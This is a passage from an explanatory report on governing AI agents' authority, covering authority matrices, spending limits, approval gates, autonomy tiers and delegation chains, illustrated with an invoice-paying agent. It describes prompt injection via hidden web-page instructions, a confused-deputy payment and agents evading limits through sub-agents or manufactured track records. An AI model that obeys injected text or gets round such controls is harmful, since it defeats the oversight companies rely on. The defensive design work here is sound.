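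A running total also makes timing important. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a cap on each transfer, which software can check from the request alone, with a budget rule, which depends on a changing record. Suppose the agent has spent €2,000 of its €2,500 and makes two €500 requests at once. If the application checks both before recording either, both pass and the total reaches €3,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step, so the first request processed reserves the remaining €500 and the other fails the check.

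Commercial payment services do not always keep totals this strictly. When a business issues payment cards through Stripe, a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. Lithic, another card provider, warns in *Spend Limits* that cards may exceed their limits in rare cases. A 30-second delay hardly matters for an employee with a company card, but an agent could make many purchases in that time.

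Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, guidance for companies whose agents pay in digital currency, recommends giving each agent a separate account with a small balance and topping it up on a schedule. The agent then cannot spend more than the account holds, even if someone has misconfigured the other limits.

A spending limit has to specify its period. Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, so a card could be charged a full day's allowance just before midnight and another just after. Lithic prevents this by counting back 24 hours from each purchase.

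It must also specify what the total covers. AWS's *Temporal policies*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, describes rules that can total an agent's earlier actions, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours. A new session starts a new count, so if the invoice agent opened a session for each batch of bills, a limit of €2,500 a day would in practice become €2,500 a batch. Stripe, by contrast, can apply a limit across all the cards a person holds. A limit per supplier works only if the software recognises when two records belong to the same supplier.

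Limits can overlap, and payment systems handle this in opposite ways. Circle, which provides digital-currency wallets for agents, requires limits per transaction, day, week and month. When a general limit and a narrower one both apply, Circle enforces the stricter one. *AESP* approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so a tight policy for a risky supplier would have no effect if a looser general policy covered the same payments.

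The same method works for actions that do not involve money. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage cloud software, includes limits on how many changes an agent can make in a given period. The invoice company could cap the number of supplier records its agent edits in a day.

### Substitutes and defaults

Zeltser's table barely covers what happens when the usual approver is away. One sample row lists an on-call lead for after hours, but the blank template has no field for a substitute. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sending unanswered requests to a secondary reviewer or to management, or using a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the action. The matrix should specify the substitute and how long a request waits before it moves on.

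An authority matrix should also record what happens if an approver doesn't reply. In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for developers, a request to transfer money waits five minutes, and the software refuses it if nobody replies. But an example in the documentation for Agno, a toolkit for building agents, treats an email draft as approved after five minutes without a reply. An approver who used both systems could easily misjudge what happens when they ignore a request.

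Refusal is usually the better default, though it can also do harm. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* questions whether denying access is always the safe choice in physical systems such as cars and aircraft. Office work has milder versions of the problem. If nobody approves the electricity bill, the company may pay a late fee or eventually lose its supply. If nobody approves isolating an infected computer, the intruder can continue the attack. The sensible default depends on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more damage in the time it takes to reach someone.

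A separate default covers actions that no row mentions. Microsoft's sample policy refuses a transfer when nobody answers, but it allows any tool that its rules do not list, so the agent can write files because no rule covers it. AWS's temporal policies refuse any request that no rule permits, and *AESP* sends such requests to a person. Payment companies often supply a default amount instead. Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day if no spending limits are set, and Circle allows 100 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) per month.

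Zeltser omits a class of action from a row only if it never occurs in that workflow. This keeps the table short but leaves undefined what the software should do if the agent attempts the action anyway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* avoids such gaps by filling in every cell of a twelve-cell grid. It sorts an agent's tools into those that observe, propose, change or delete, and sets a rule for each kind in development, staging (a final test environment) and live systems. For example, an agent may change the development system freely, but needs approval to change the live one and may not delete anything there.

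The matrix must also specify who may edit it, since anyone who can raise a limit can in effect approve the payments the higher limit allows. Fireblocks advises companies to require two approvers for any change to spending rules.

### A complete matrix for the invoice agent

The tables below apply these columns and additions to the invoice agent, using invented values. The first table has a row for each action because the limits would not fit in a single row.

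| Action | Class and level | What the agent may do alone | Who checks | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | Read L4 | Read purchasing data, but not payroll | Internal auditor samples the log quarterly | Reading continues |
| Change a supplier's contact details | Write L3 | Change up to 10 records a day | Finance manager can stop a change within an hour | The change takes effect |
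| Add a supplier's new bank account | Write L2 | Nothing | Finance manager, after phoning the supplier on a number at least 30 days old | The old account stays in use |
| Email a payment date | Send L3 | Send fixed wording to addresses on file | Accounts assistant reads 20 a week | Emails continue |
| Send any other email | Send L2 | Nothing | Accounts assistant | The email stays in drafts |
| Pay a matched invoice | Spend L3 | Pay up to €2,000 per payment, €5,000 per supplier in 30 days and €10,000 in 24 hours, but only to accounts at least 30 days old | Finance manager reads a list every Friday | Payments continue |
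| Make any other payment | Spend L2 | Nothing | Finance manager | The payment waits, and the chief financial officer hears after two working days |
| Mark a duplicate invoice as void | Write L3 | Mark up to 50 a week | Finance manager reads a monthly list | Marking continues |
| Permanently delete a void duplicate | Delete L2 | Nothing | Finance manager | The duplicate stays |

The remaining entries apply to the whole workflow:

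| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting event | An invoice or a supplier's message arrives |
| Accountable person | Chief financial officer |
| Substitute approver | Financial controller, if a request has waited four working hours |
| Remaining risk | The agent pays small forged bills that copy details from genuine orders |
| Safeguard | The agent's own payments come from a separate account with no more than €10,000 in it |
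| Events that reopen the levels | One payment to a wrong account returns all payments to L2; a new model reopens every level; two quarters without errors justify reviewing the limits |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |
| Action not listed | The application refuses it and notifies the finance manager |
| Changes to the table | Chief financial officer and head of internal audit, jointly |

These entries are stricter than the arrangement described earlier, which let the agent change any supplier record after an hour and delete duplicates by itself. A new bank account now needs approval because the agent reads letters and emails that a thief could have forged. The finance manager has to call an older phone number because the agent can still change contact details without approval, so a thief could have the number changed first and then answer the call.

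Marking a duplicate as void counts as a write because the agent can remove the mark, but permanent deletion has to wait for the manager. The delay does little harm, since an undeleted duplicate only takes up some storage.

Once the limits are written out, the company can also calculate the worst case. The agent can spend €10,000 a day, and the manager reads the list once a week, so bad payments could reach €50,000 over five working days. They would have to involve at least ten suppliers, because each has a limit of €5,000. If the chief financial officer decides that this is too much, a weekly limit of €20,000 would reduce the possible loss without adding approvals on a normal day, provided the company's small bills usually total less than that.

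### From the table to working controls

None of these entries restrains the agent until someone turns it into a software setting or a manual check. Fireblocks, for example, states that its own payment agent has no spending limits in its code. The agent will pay any price the account can cover unless a separate policy rule blocks the payment.

Written instructions to the agent are a weak way to enforce limits on its authority. Subbarayalu warns that injected text or a later instruction can override rules in the agent's prompt, and recommends a separate check that every consequential action must pass. To enforce L2 for deletions, Zeltser would remove the agent's permission to delete and have the email product queue each request until a person approves it.

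Many products cannot enforce a table this detailed. Zeltser finds that few can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. Outlook, for example, separates permission to send mail from permission to read and edit it, but some of Gmail's broader permissions combine sending with reading. If the invoice company's email system offered only a combined permission, the agent could send any message it drafted. The company could record the gap in the table and add a manual check. If no check would work, Zeltser advises lowering the grant to a level the company can enforce.

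The same agent may also work under several rows. Suppose the invoice agent also helps organise staff events and may email anyone for that purpose. If it uses one login for both jobs, the looser permission applies to supplier emails too. Zeltser therefore gives the agent a separate identity for each workflow and does not let the agent choose which one to use.

Settings that were configured correctly can later stop matching the table. In Microsoft's sample policy, the rule for money transfers is a refusal with a message saying that the action requires human approval. The program looks for that phrase and sends the request to a reviewer. If an editor deletes the phrase, the program refuses every transfer, and nobody may notice until a genuine one fails. That error is safe, but deleting the whole rule would allow transfers without approval, because the policy permits anything its rules do not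 mention. Microsoft recommends automated tests of how the policy treats each tool, and Zeltser suggests regularly comparing a sample of rows with the actual settings.

### What a table cannot capture

A matrix governs actions, but many instructions to an agent describe a goal. Suppose the chief financial officer tells the invoice agent to "keep as much cash in the bank as possible". The agent could delay every payment to the last permitted day, including those to a small supplier that depends on prompt payment. Each step would comply with the matrix, but no row covers whether the company wants to treat its suppliers that way.

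Sebastian and colleagues separate a decision's ambiguity from its risk, and call a decision ambiguous if the data allow several reasonable answers. The telecoms company One New Zealand uses an agent to analyse its network and recommend how to manage power, but people make the decision because it involves trade-offs between reliability, customer experience and cost. An authority matrix can put the agent at L1 for such work, but it cannot make the trade-offs or settle a company's priorities, however detailed it is.

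Risk can also depend on circumstances that a fixed row does not cover. A €1,900 payment that is routine at eleven in the morning deserves attention at three on a Sunday morning, after forty others. AWS suggests combining fixed categories with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. A company can write some of these signals into its limits, but only if it anticipates them.

An agent may also gain new kinds of action that the matrix doesn't cover. Subbarayalu uses the term "authority drift" for the gradual, unapproved widening of what an agent does as it gains new connections or accumulates memory. In one example, an agent that could only read and summarise becomes able to notify outside partners through a new integration. If the invoice company updates its accounting software and the new version can apply for short-term credit, its agent may gain a way to borrow money,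 which has no row in the table. Under the company's default, the application should refuse the request, but this works only if it recognises borrowing as a new action. If the update places borrowing inside the existing payment tool, a loan request could pass the same checks as a stationery bill.

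## Choosing how much authority to give for each action

The €2,000 limit in the invoice agent's matrix is only an example, and a real company needs a basis for choosing its own. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. The agent then takes some actions alone, notifies a person about others, and waits for approval of the rest. Applying the same oversight to every action would either delay routine work or let serious decisions through unchecked.

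### What to assess

Some ratings combine the size of the possible harm with how reversible it is. The scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) runs from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A single score is convenient, but it can hide which safeguard an action needs. Paying €50 to a thief can't be reversed, but the loss is small, so a spending limit is enough. Overwriting the contact details of 3,000 suppliers is serious, but the company can reverse it if it has a tested way to restore them.

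Being able to undo an action also helps only if a person or agent notices the mistake. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, includes a system with no approver, where the agent can revert its own changes. The agent reverted something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm. It reverted nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The mistakes in the first group may have been easier to spot, so the difference in harm doesn't measure the effect of reverting alone.

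How much authority to give an agent also depends on how easily someone can check the result. A clerk can compare an invoice with a purchase order in a minute, but judging a supplier's new contract terms takes expertise. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, notes that reviewers only need to be able to verify the work, which is usually easier than producing it. If nobody can verify it, Bara would not delegate the task at the proposed level of autonomy.

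The last criterion is the agent's record on this particular task, because a model's excellent reports are very little evidence that it will pay the right supplier.

### HAIF's decision table

Bara turns such ratings into "tiers" of autonomy. At Tier 1, a person does the work with AI support. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before use. At Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no earlier data. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit the work periodically. "AI-restricted" means the team does not use AI for the task.

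The table uses four ratings. One is structure, which is how well defined the task is. Reversibility counts only as part of the consequence of an error.

| Structure, ease of checking and record | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High structure, easy to check, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High structure, easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
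| High structure, moderately easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium structure, moderately easy to check, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium structure, moderately easy to check, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Low structure or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Unproven record | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | AI-restricted |

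A person reviews all high-consequence work, however good the AI's record is. A task that is hard to check stays at Tier 1 even when the stakes are low.

Paying a matched invoice is well structured and easy to check. With a mature record and medium consequences, it would reach Tier 3, close to what the invoice company's matrix allows. But Bara lists financial harm under high consequence, and on that reading every payment belongs at Tier 2, whether for €18 or €18,000. The company would have to define "high" in euros before it could use the table.

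Some combinations have no row in the table, such as a well-structured, easily checked task with an emerging record. Bara's example is also more permissive than the table in places. In it, a software team assigns Tier 1 to a script that changes live data, although the consequence is high and the AI's record is only emerging. Under the closest row, the team could not use AI for the task. Bara acknowledges that the framework's thresholds are estimates that nobody has yet tested in the field.

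### When an approval gate pays for itself

A simple calculation can suggest where to set a limit in euros. It is an illustration, not an established standard. Suppose a share p of the agent's payments is harmful and each harmful payment costs the company L. Without an approval gate, the average loss per payment is p × L. With one, the reviewer stops a share d of the harmful payments (the catch rate), and every review costs r. The average cost is then p × (1 − d) × L + r. The gate saves money when

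p × d × L > r.

Let p be 0.2%, or two payments in a thousand, and let r be €2, about three minutes of a clerk's time. In Anthropic's test on dangerous coding commands, people caught 13.6% and an automated reviewer caught 89%. With a catch rate of 13.6%, review saves money only if a bad payment would cost more than about €7,350. With a catch rate of 89%, that threshold falls to about €1,120. Catch rates for invoices may differ, so these figures mainly show how much the threshold depends on the catch rate. If the finance manager caught only 13.6% of bad payments, requiring approval for payments between €2,000 and €7,350 would cost more than it saved.

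L is the loss, which can be much smaller than the payment if the payment can be reversed. If the agent pays an honest supplier €6,000 twice, the company may lose only the hour it takes to get a refund, but if the money goes to a thief, it may lose all €6,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a similar formula, which assumes that review prevents all harm. In its simplest form, the formula has the organisation review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and no actions otherwise. For the invoice company, this would put the threshold at €1,000, which is too low because a real reviewer at the same cost would not prevent all harm.

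Reviewers can also catch more errors with more effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed drafts with planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in companies' financial statements. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Suppose an invoice reviewer followed the same pattern and each lookup cost €0.50. For a possible loss of €2,000, the first lookup would prevent €1.28 of losses on average, but later ones would prevent only about €0.30 to €0.35 each, less than they cost, so the reviewer should stop after one. For a possible loss of €8,000, all nine would be worthwhile.

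A gate also has costs that the simple rule leaves out. Let f be the share of harmless payments that the reviewer wrongly refuses, W the cost of each wrongful refusal, and t the average cost of delay per payment. The gate then pays when

p × d × L > r + (1 − p) × f × W + t.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of Anthropic's automated reviewer, cites Anthropic's own figure of 0.4% for wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal cost the invoice company €50 in late fees and phone calls, and delay cost €0.50 per payment, the threshold at an 89% catch rate would rise from about €1,120 to about €1,520.

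Some other reviewers refuse far more often. Five automated approvers in *Shall We Approve?* wrongly blocked between 0% and 15.7% of harmless tasks designed to resemble dangerous ones. The approver at 15.7% caught the harmful command in only 14.7% of the dangerous tasks. With those two rates and the same assumed costs, the invoice threshold would exceed €35,000. The approver that never wrongly blocked a task caught none of the harmful commands, so a low rate of wrongful refusals doesn't by itself show that an approver works well.

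How much harm a delay does depends on the work. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, argues that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission to make a routine web request. An invoice due in two weeks can wait a day with almost no harm. Waiving approval for urgent bills would be unwise, even though the formula might support it, because a forger can also mark a bill "urgent".

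### Losses that an average hides

Suppose one kind of action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a €5 million loss, which would bankrupt the company. The average loss is €5 per action. A €2 review with a 13.6% catch rate would save €0.68 on average, so a company following the rule would skip the review. But if the loss occurred, the company would be bankrupt and could not make up the money over the next million actions.

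For ruinous losses, limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on approval, since even an 89% catch rate lets through about one harmful action in nine. The separate account holding €10,000 limits the invoice agent's own payments in this way. A person should still review any very high-stakes action that has to remain possible. Anthropic recommends such review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, despite its test results.

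An agent can also repeat the same error across many actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a purchasing agent that is allowed to reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page once would probably have placed one bad order.

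The simple rule can undervalue review here, because catching one bad order may prevent all the later ones. If a reviewer had an independent 13.6% chance of catching each bad order, the first catch would come after about seven orders on average. But a reviewer who never looks up market prices would miss all forty for the same reason.

The book adds a factor for errors that spread through unreviewed actions. In its example, if the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. If the harm is 80% of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of them. The simple rule would require no review in either case. The book uses an invented value for the factor and acknowledges that nobody has measured it in a working system.

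The company's calculation can also omit losses that fall on others. The rival supplier lost forty chances to sell, although it had no part in the decision to use an agent. If the invoice agent wrongly withholds €900 from a small supplier, the company keeps the money while the supplier may be unable to pay its staff. The company could include such losses in L, but it has little financial incentive to look for them. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval before the agent withholds payment from a small supplier, doesn't depend on anyone estimating these losses.

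### Decisions people want to make themselves

People may want to keep a decision even if an agent would make it well. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed professional developers at Microsoft, using open questions to ask where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle and why.

The analysis covers 448 developers and 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three AI models sorted the responses into five levels, by majority vote, according to the most autonomy the developer would accept. Two researchers recoded a sample by hand, and their results closely matched the models'. At L1 the AI has no role, and at L2 it only makes suggestions. At L3 it can do the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At L4 it acts unless the developer objects, and at L5 it acts alone.

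The median response was L3 (explicit approval), and 74% of responses were at that level or below, with 10% at L4 and 16% at L5. The median was also L3 for writing code, running infrastructure, and the group of tasks that includes testing, code review and security. It was L2 for design and planning, and for the group that includes mentoring, learning and communication. Some developers wanted no AI in mentoring because they saw it as a relationship between people.

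The odds of accepting a higher level were 58% lower for design and planning than for ordinary development work, and 67% higher for testing, review and security. Developers often saw AI as an extra safeguard in these last three areas, though most still wanted the final say.

The more developers identified with a task, the less autonomy they would give the AI. One wanted to keep some of the coding because they enjoyed solving the problems. Developers who felt highly accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, even if they welcomed its suggestions. The task's perceived importance made no significant difference.

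The respondents all worked for one company that strongly promotes AI. The researchers invited 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses, then excluded 412 people because their written answers had too little content. Developers with strong views are therefore probably overrepresented. The survey also measured what developers want, not how well they review.

A company has a reason to ask its staff before it raises an agent's authority, because they may prefer to handle some tasks themselves. A finance manager, for example, may want to phone a long-standing supplier about a late payment, even though the agent could write a good email. The cost rule would not account for this preference, because the email contains no error.

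### Raising and lowering authority

Bara would move an AI system up a tier only after a minimum number of work cycles: three to reach Tier 2, five more to reach Tier 3 and another eight to reach Tier 4. During those cycles, the system must make no critical errors and keep its error rate below a set threshold. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without formal approval. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because promoting a system too early can cost money before anyone notices, whereas an unnecessary demotion adds some reviewing time.

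A count of cycles does not show how much evidence the company has, however. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is q. The chance that n independent cases all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. That chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3/n.

To show a failure rate below 0.2%, the company needs about 1,500 cases without errors. Its matrix allows a review of the limits after two quarters without errors. At 60 payments a week, this gives 1,560 cases, just enough. At 10 payments a week, it gives only 260, and the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%. Bara's eight cycles, at two weeks each and 60 payments a week, would give 960 cases, and the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. If one case fails, the company needs about 2,400 cases to show a rate below 0.2%.

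These figures assume that someone would have noticed any failure. If the checkers catch only 13.6% of bad payments, the company needs about 11,000 apparently clean cases to show the same thing. It would do better to audit 1,500 payments thoroughly than to skim many more. The cases also have to be independent and similar to the work the agent will do next. A thousand monthly bills from the same phone company are little evidence of how the agent handles a new supplier, and even a varied record is little evidence of how it would handle a forger who has not yet targeted the company.

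*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that the user set a fixed ceiling when granting authority. Good evidence can raise the agent's current authority up to the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. The agent's current authority can fall at any time. For example, the chief financial officer might start the invoice agent at €500 per payment, with a ceiling of €5,000. The ceiling is needed because an agent may be able to manufacture the evidence used to raise its authority, for example by splitting large bills into hundreds of easy payments.

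An agent's track record is also a less reliable guide when its task changes. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain in which AI agents ran the companies. Greater autonomy helped companies further from the final customer and harmed those closer, although the overall link between autonomy and cost was weak. An agent that has earned authority in one part of a business should not automatically have the same authority in another.

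### Tying authority to current evidence

A model update raises the same problem. Shajari (2026) proposes in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that software recalculate an agent's authority whenever the evidence supporting it stops applying.

Shajari distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. Suppose the invoice agent has paid 1,500 bills correctly and the company then replaces its model. The record is still accurate, but it no longer supports the €2,000 limit. The record can also stop supporting the limit when the agent is unchanged, for instance if the company buys a competitor and inherits 300 unfamiliar suppliers.

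The proposed system lists the conditions that each piece of evidence depends on. When a condition changes, the system works out which claims about the agent still have support, then uses a policy set by people to convert those claims into limits on the agent's authority. That authority can never exceed a ceiling that a person has set. New evidence can restore lost authority, and it doesn't have to come from live work. For example, the invoice company could run the new model on last year's bills without sending any money and compare its decisions with the correct ones.

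Shajari tested a prototype on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. At first, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market moved into conditions that the earlier evaluation had not covered, the prototype cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live orders, so the agent could only propose simulated trades for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the prototype restored the agent's authority. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect on that authority, as intended.

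In another test, two policies received the same evidence about a market change. The cautious one cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000. People still have to decide how much risk to accept, even when the software tracks the evidence correctly.

Each authorisation also carries a version number, which changes whenever the agent's authority changes. The prototype blocked an order that the agent tried to carry out after its authority had been cut, although the order had been authorised before the cut. For the invoice company, this would stop a payment approved on Monday from going out on Wednesday if Tuesday's model update had lowered the limit.

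The tests show that the prototype follows its rules in one simulated setting, but not that those rules choose the right limits. Shajari also did not test gradual increases in authority from a low starting point. The system responds only to conditions that somebody has listed. If nobody records that the invoice agent earned its authority on digital invoices, the agent will keep the same limit when suppliers start sending blurred scans.

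## How authority passes to agents and approval requests return to people

An authority matrix works only if authority passes from the person who holds it to the agent, and on to any other agents that do part of the job. When an agent needs to do something beyond its authority, a request must go back to a person who can approve it. Companies increasingly split work among specialised agents, so a payment may pass through several programs before it reaches the bank.

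### Borrowed logins and limited credentials

Letting the invoice agent use the finance manager's login is the easiest way to give it access to the bank. This amounts to what *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls full delegation, where the agent acts for someone without constraints. Under scoped delegation, the agent may use only some of that person's permissions.

With the manager's login, the agent could pay salaries or approve its own payments, because the bank cannot tell which of them is acting. The bank's log would show the manager's name beside everything either of them did. The company would have to lock out the manager as well to stop the agent.

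A borrowed login can also mislead a service about what the agent can do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the record, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end.

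The alternative is to give the agent its own credential, a digital key that identifies it and opens only certain functions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the main types. A static API key works like a password that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets people grant an app limited access without sharing their password, as when a calendar app reads someone's flight bookings. But OAuth permissions are often coarse. For example, a permission named "email.send" does not restrict the recipients or purpose of the emails.

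Some other credentials prove which program is running, and others prove that the sender holds a secret key, which makes a stolen credential harder to reuse. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single type is enough and recommend combining several.

They also prefer to issue authority only when an action needs it. The invoice agent's permanent credential would prove only its identity. When the agent asked to pay a €1,800 bill, the software would check the request and issue a credential for that payment. An attacker who took over the agent could still ask for payments, but would find no unused payment authority to steal.

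### Proving who delegated what

A bank or supplier also needs to know whom an agent is acting for. South and colleagues propose adding two new digital documents, called tokens, to existing website login systems. The user's ID token identifies the person, as it does today. A new agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the second new token, a delegation token, to permit this agent to act within a stated scope. This token refers to the other two and should include an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it.

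If the invoice company's bank supported this design, it could verify the chief financial officer's signature and the €2,000 limit before accepting a payment. The limit would then apply even if the company's own software failed to check it.

Someone still has to write the scope. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too imprecise to enforce on their own, since people may disagree about the meaning of terms such as "private email". They suggest that a language model translate the instructions into structured rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. For example, a user might let an agent edit the folders for one project but not open the financial folders. The user has to understand the rules well enough to notice translation errors. South and colleagues leave testing the translation step to future work.

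Their proposal dates from January 2025. In 2026, Surapani and colleagues still found no widely adopted vocabulary for describing approved purposes and delegation chains in a form services can enforce. A company and its bank could both accept delegation tokens but disagree about what "matched invoice" means.

### The intersection rule

Suppose the company adds a payment agent, which makes transfers for several departments, and the invoice agent asks it to pay bills. Under the intersection rule, a sub-agent receives only the permissions that it asks for and that its delegator already holds. If H is the set of permissions the delegator holds and Q is the set the sub-agent requests, the grant is

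G = H ∩ Q.

For example:

H = {read invoices, email payment dates, pay matched invoices}

Q = {pay matched invoices, read bank balance}

G = {pay matched invoices}

The payment agent cannot send emails for this task because it did not request that permission. It cannot read the bank balance because the invoice agent does not have that permission to pass on. When the two agents have different numerical limits, the lower one applies. If the invoice agent may pay up to €2,000 and the payment agent's own limit is €50,000, the limit for this task is €2,000.

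The rule matters most when the sub-agent is more powerful than the agent that calls it. Suppose the payment agent also works for the payroll department, so its full set of permissions is

P = {pay matched invoices, pay salaries, refund customers}.

A forged letter leads the invoice agent to request a €4,000 "salary" payment. If the software checks only whether the payment agent may pay salaries, the payment goes through. Security researchers call this failure a confused deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a case where an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Under the intersection rule, the software refuses the payment because H ∩ P contains only the payment of matched invoices. The payroll department can still have the same agent pay salaries, because that request comes through a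 different chain.

An agent might also try to get around its limits by launching a new agent with broader permissions. To prevent this, the software has to treat the new agent as a delegate of the agent that launched it and apply the same rule.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends the rule to four parts of a grant: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). Two grants combine as

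S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

An agent can pass a sub-agent only permissions it holds itself, and the sub-agent inherits every prohibition on the agent, plus any the agent adds. Suppose the company forbids reading confidential documents and sending external email in the same session. The invoice agent cannot avoid the ban by reading a confidential document itself and having a sub-agent send the email, because the software tracks the whole session.

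*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that under such a rule a chain of any length cannot increase the original authority. Each grant is a subset of the one before it, so the last is also a subset of the first. The proof holds in practice only if the credential contains the actual limits, not just a label such as "payments", and the software that checks each request can evaluate them.

Sub-agents also have to share one running total, just as simultaneous requests from one agent do. Otherwise two payment agents that each saw €3,000 left of the invoice agent's daily limit could spend €6,000 between them.

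Checking delegation chains is unlikely to be too slow. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on one implementation, which took about 0.22 milliseconds per step in a test on 5,400 generated chains.

Even under this rule, a payment agent with a valid grant can still pay a forged bill for €1,900.

### Ending a grant and tracing an action

Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to revoke a grant besides the end of the task, including a leaked credential, a change of model or prompt, and unusual activity. They also distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it, and keep the records in both cases. If the finance manager sees an odd payment, the company can promptly suspend the invoice agent and investigate before deciding whether to retire it.

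Revocation has to reach sub-agents too. If the company shuts down the invoice agent while the payment agent is working through forty bills, the payment agent may keep paying them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls such sub-agents "orphaned instances" and advises that permission changes interrupt tasks already under way. If the software checked that the grant was still valid before each payment, it would leave the remaining bills unpaid.

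*AAP* (2026), a draft internet protocol, combines short-lived grants with a time limit for notifying other organisations of a revocation. Short lifetimes also help if the notice never arrives, because a stolen ten-minute credential works for at most ten minutes. Bucci and Lu add that software should refuse an action when it cannot reach the service that checks authority. Otherwise an attacker could get payments through by causing an outage.

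After an incident, the company needs to know which grant each action relied on. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that ordinary logs can record every call between programs without showing this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require the authority at every step to be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a person.

A useful log also includes refusals. In an example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent asks a sub-agent to analyse a quarterly document, and the sub-agent tries to write to the user's mailbox. The software refuses because the task did not include permission to do so. From the log, an auditor can see the chain of delegation, the limits at each step and where the sub-agent tried to exceed them.

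Muruaga protects the log with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing or removing an entry in the middle leaves a hash that no longer matches. Someone could still delete the latest entries unnoticed, unless the company keeps a copy of the most recent hash elsewhere or uses storage that does not allow deletion.

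### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies signed delegation to shopping. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco, a payments company. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that work on the standard will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed digital documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items. A Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different basket.

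When the buyer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the merchant signs it. The buyer then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The approval produces "closed" mandates for that exact purchase.

A buyer who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance, which set conditions for the purchase. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The open mandates include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the buyer's conditions. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.

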